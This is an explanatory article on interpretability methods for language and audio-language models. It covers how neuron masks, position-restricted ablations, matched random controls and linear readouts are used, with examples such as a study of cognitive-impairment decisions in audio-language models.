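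The same neurons may not work at every position with the same role. Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced the circuit's success in transferring number from 83% to 42%. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase had little effect. The adverb replaced a noun as the token at the prediction position, which may be why the neurons there had less control.

### Neurons that affect decisions about cognitive impairment

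Zhao and colleagues compared positions in audio-language models, which take recordings as well as text. Each prompt contained an older adult's description of a kitchen scene, as a recording, a transcript or both. The model chose between "The speaker is cognitively healthy" and "The speaker is cognitively impaired". Zhao and colleagues ran every prompt with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a constant preference for the letter "A" would cancel out.

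The researchers started with eight models and kept the five that met their requirements for accuracy and for having enough confident, correct answers to study. In these models, they recorded how often each neuron's gate output was positive for healthy and impaired speakers. They put the neurons with the largest differences into two sets, called masks. The "healthy" mask contained neurons whose gates were positive more often for healthy speakers, and the "impaired" mask contained neurons whose gates were positive more often for impaired speakers. Each mask contained 0.5% of the model's MLP neurons, or 2,211 neurons in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 23,592 in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Twelve combinations of model and input type gave 24 masks.

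The intervention set the gate outputs of these neurons to zero, which also sets their activations to zero.

Zeroing a healthy mask should make "impaired" more likely, and zeroing an impaired mask should make it less likely. For each mask, Zhao and colleagues drew 20 random masks with the same number of neurons in every layer. A mask passed if its effects on both the probability and the log-odds of "impaired" differed significantly from those of its random masks, in the predicted direction. Seven of the 24 masks passed, across three models. The four strongest, called primary masks, shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, multiplying the odds by roughly 5 to 13. The random masks shifted the log-odds by at most 0.17 on average. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing the primary healthy mask changed 88% of correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random masks.

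A rank p-value from 20 controls cannot be small enough to remain significant after correction for 24 tests, so Zhao and colleagues used a t-test, which can give smaller p-values but assumes that the random masks' effects are roughly normally distributed. To check the result without that assumption, they counted the masks whose effects were beyond those of all 20 random masks. They found nine, compared with about one expected by chance.

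### Matching on activity

To check whether activity explained the effects, Zhao and colleagues compared the eight strongest masks with another 20 sets each, matched within every layer on two properties:

- Activation probability is the share of token positions where the neuron's gate output is positive. It stands in for support.
- Mean gate activation is the average gate output. It stands in for magnitude.

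Six of the eight masks passed this harder test, including all four primary masks. The activity-matched sets had much more variable effects than the random masks, so the masks passed by smaller margins. In one of the two failures, zeroing Qwen3-Omni-30B's impaired mask shifted the log-odds by −0.83, but zeroing its activity-matched sets shifted them by an average of +1.60.

Both measures are imperfect substitutes, because the gate output is only one of an activation's two factors. If two neurons both have a gate output of 0.5, but W_up x is 4 for one and −0.2 for the other, their activations are 2 and −0.1. The gate statistics don't capture this difference in magnitude and sign. The match also doesn't account for the lengths of the output vectors.

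These masks are too large to test a hypothesis about a single neuron. A mask of thousands of neurons can have a large effect even if most of them do nothing or some have opposing effects. When Zhao and colleagues doubled Kimi-Audio's primary mask by adding the next-ranked neurons, its effect on the probability of "impaired" fell from 26.7 to 6.4 percentage points. The added neurons must have offset most of the original effect.

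### Influence before the final token

The position tests used four masks from Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o-4.5. Three were primary masks. The fourth was another Kimi-Audio mask that had passed the main test. It replaced the remaining primary mask, from Qwen3-Omni-30B, because the researchers' code couldn't restrict interventions by position in that model. The table gives the change in the probability of "impaired", in percentage points. An asterisk means that the effect passed the comparison with 20 random masks zeroed at the same positions.

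| Where the neurons were zeroed | Kimi-Audio, healthy mask (plain transcript) | Kimi-Audio, healthy mask (annotated transcript) | MiniCPM-o-4.5, impaired mask (speech only) | MiniCPM-o-4.5, impaired mask (speech and transcript) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | +22.8* | +26.7* | −21.2* | −25.3* |
| All but the final token | +22.2* | +25.2* | −21.7* | −26.1* |
| Recording | +6.9* | +3.8 | −10.0* | −8.4* |
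| Transcript | +2.2* | +1.6 | none in prompt | −3.4* |
| Before the recording and transcript | +4.2* | +2.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| After the recording and transcript | +11.7 | +16.6* | −11.2* | −15.7* |
| Final token only | +0.9 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +1.7 |

Zeroing the neurons at every token except the final one had almost the same effect as zeroing them everywhere, while zeroing them only at the final token did very little. The masks therefore act mostly at earlier tokens, and attention carries their influence to the answer. Testing only the final token would have missed nearly all of the effect.

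Among the earlier tokens, the largest effects came after the recording and transcript, where the prompt gives the question and answer options. This segment is short, so its token count doesn't explain its large effect. But for MiniCPM's speech-only mask, the effect was only slightly larger after the recording (−11.2) than during it (−10.0). The study compared each position with its own random masks, not with other positions, so it provides only descriptive evidence that the later tokens matter more.

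The first column shows why position-matched controls are necessary. An effect of 4.2 points was enough to pass before the content, but 11.7 points was not enough after it. The effects of random masks vary more after the content, so an effect must be larger to stand out there. Zeroing the same random masks at every token wouldn't have revealed this difference. However, these controls matched the chosen neurons only by layer. The activity-matched comparison covered the whole prompt, so the chosen neurons may still be unusually active at the question and options.

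The location of the effect also depended partly on the answer format. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on the three primary masks with a paraphrased prompt and with options labelled "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B". The contrast between the final token and the rest remained in both variants. The effect after the content remained with the paraphrased prompt, but with numeric labels it no longer passed for any mask. For MiniCPM's speech-only mask, it fell from −11.2 to −3.6 points, while the effect during the recording changed only from −10.0 to −8.5. The neurons' influence at the options may therefore be related to choosing between letters.

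### Tokens before the recording as a negative control

The tokens before the recording serve as a negative control. Because attention is causal, the model's activations at these tokens are the same for every speaker. Zeroing neurons there can't remove evidence about the speaker, so any effect must have another explanation.

In MiniCPM, zeroing the masks before the recording had almost no effect, as one would expect if they worked by processing evidence. Zeroing one of Kimi-Audio's masks at the opening tokens raised the probability of "impaired" by 4.2 points, about 19% of the effect of zeroing it at every token except the last. Part of this mask's influence therefore comes from the opening of the prompt, before any information about the person appears.

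This control may show an effect even when the neurons process evidence elsewhere. Later tokens can attend to the opening, so changing it may alter how the model handles the recording. The control can still keep a researcher from interpreting every effect as the removal of evidence.

Kimi-Audio's result fits a broader finding that the masks mainly control how readily the model answers "impaired". Zeroing them left the model's ranking of speakers by likelihood of impairment largely the same, whereas removing most of the evidence about impairment should have changed it. For the four primary masks, adding one constant to every speaker's log-odds explained 61–91% of the mean squared change. With this constant subtracted, 90–97% of the decisions matched those of the unmodified model.

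### Readable information elsewhere

Information about impairment was much more widespread than control over the decision. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each speaker's diagnosis from the masked neurons' average gate activations over the prompt. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen impaired speaker above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.92–0.97, compared with 0.67–0.84 for the models' own answers.

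But readouts from random neurons and from all the neurons did about as well. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the transcripts scored 0.91. The high scores seem to reflect how easily a trained classifier can predict the diagnosis from these descriptions, not anything special about the chosen neurons. With eight neurons, the top-ranked ones beat random ones by an average of 0.118, but the gap mostly closed with 128 to 512. The advantage also wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

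Yet zeroing thousands of these random neurons barely moved the decision.

### A position that gives away the answer

Choosing the wrong token can also make a readout look impressive for an uninteresting reason. *FearCaut-Qwen* tested this while looking for information about emotions in photographs. With four possible emotion labels, random guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across labels) of 0.25.

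At layer 0, the classifier scored exactly 0.25 at the last prompt token and 0.661 at the first token of the model's answer. The higher score came from the answer token itself, which reveals the emotion the model has named, and not from the model recognising the emotion unusually early.

Neurons chosen at this position might respond to the word "fear" rather than help the model recognise fear in a photograph. Changing them there would also be too late to affect the model's choice of that word. *FearCaut-Qwen* therefore used the last prompt token for both its main analysis and its neuron ranking.

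A high score at layer 0 is a warning sign when the chosen token should be the same in every prompt, such as a final colon. It is less informative at a content token. Even the earliest layer can distinguish "Paris" from "Rome", so a high score there does not necessarily indicate a mistake.

### Copies, relays and redundant positions

An effect at one position doesn't show that the information originated there. *All for One* (2025) found that models solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from other tokens. The paper uses a form of mean ablation that replaces the model's state at a token with the average over prompts that have the same token there but differ elsewhere. This keeps the effect of the token itself and removes information from the particular context. A neuron study could average activations in the same way to help separate a token's own information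 from what it received from other tokens.

A causal effect at a position also doesn't show that the position stores the information. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studied how models copy a name from earlier in the text. The tokens around the name had a causal effect. To test whether they held a copy of the name, the researchers blocked attention from the answer position to the name, leaving only the surrounding tokens available. They concluded that these tokens generally guide later tokens in extracting the name rather than storing it themselves. For a neuron, the replacement tests described earlier can help distinguish these roles if the researcher runs them at the position being studied.

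A position where an intervention has no effect may have mattered earlier in the forward pass. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single words into two tokens and studied how Llama 2 7B recombined them. Attention in layer 1 carried information from the first token to the second, where the MLP combined the two. Scaling that layer's whole MLP output at the first token had almost no effect, but removing it at the second token lowered the similarity to the intact word's representation from 0.95 to 0.78. The first token was still essential, but attention had already carried its information to the second token before the MLP ran. Testing each position at only one layer can therefore miss a position whose information has already been carried elsewhere.

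Busigin and Pinter also found that in words split into more than two tokens, the middle tokens act as relays. If information has to pass through several tokens in turn, interrupting any one of them may have the full effect. If several tokens carry copies, interrupting any one may have almost none. These invented results for one neuron show how different the patterns can look:

| Arrangement | Fall in margin from changing token 3 | From changing token 8 | From changing both |
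|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Relay from token 3 to token 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Redundant copies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only intervening at two positions together distinguishes positions that hold redundant copies of the same information from positions that hardly matter. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested five positions by replacing the model's state at each one with an average. It treats a position as unnecessary for detecting errors if the replacement has no effect. That is reasonable for a single position, but two positions that are each unnecessary alone could still be necessary as a pair. A joint test also needs its own controls, because changing two positions disturbs the model more than changing one.

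For the same reason, researchers shouldn't present effects at separate positions as shares of a total. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading their own results this way. In their table, the effects of intervening at the recording, at the transcript, before the content and after it happen to add up to between 98% and 113% of the effect of intervening at every token except the last. The positions may contribute separately, or redundancy at some positions, which makes the sum too small, may offset relays at others, which make it too large.
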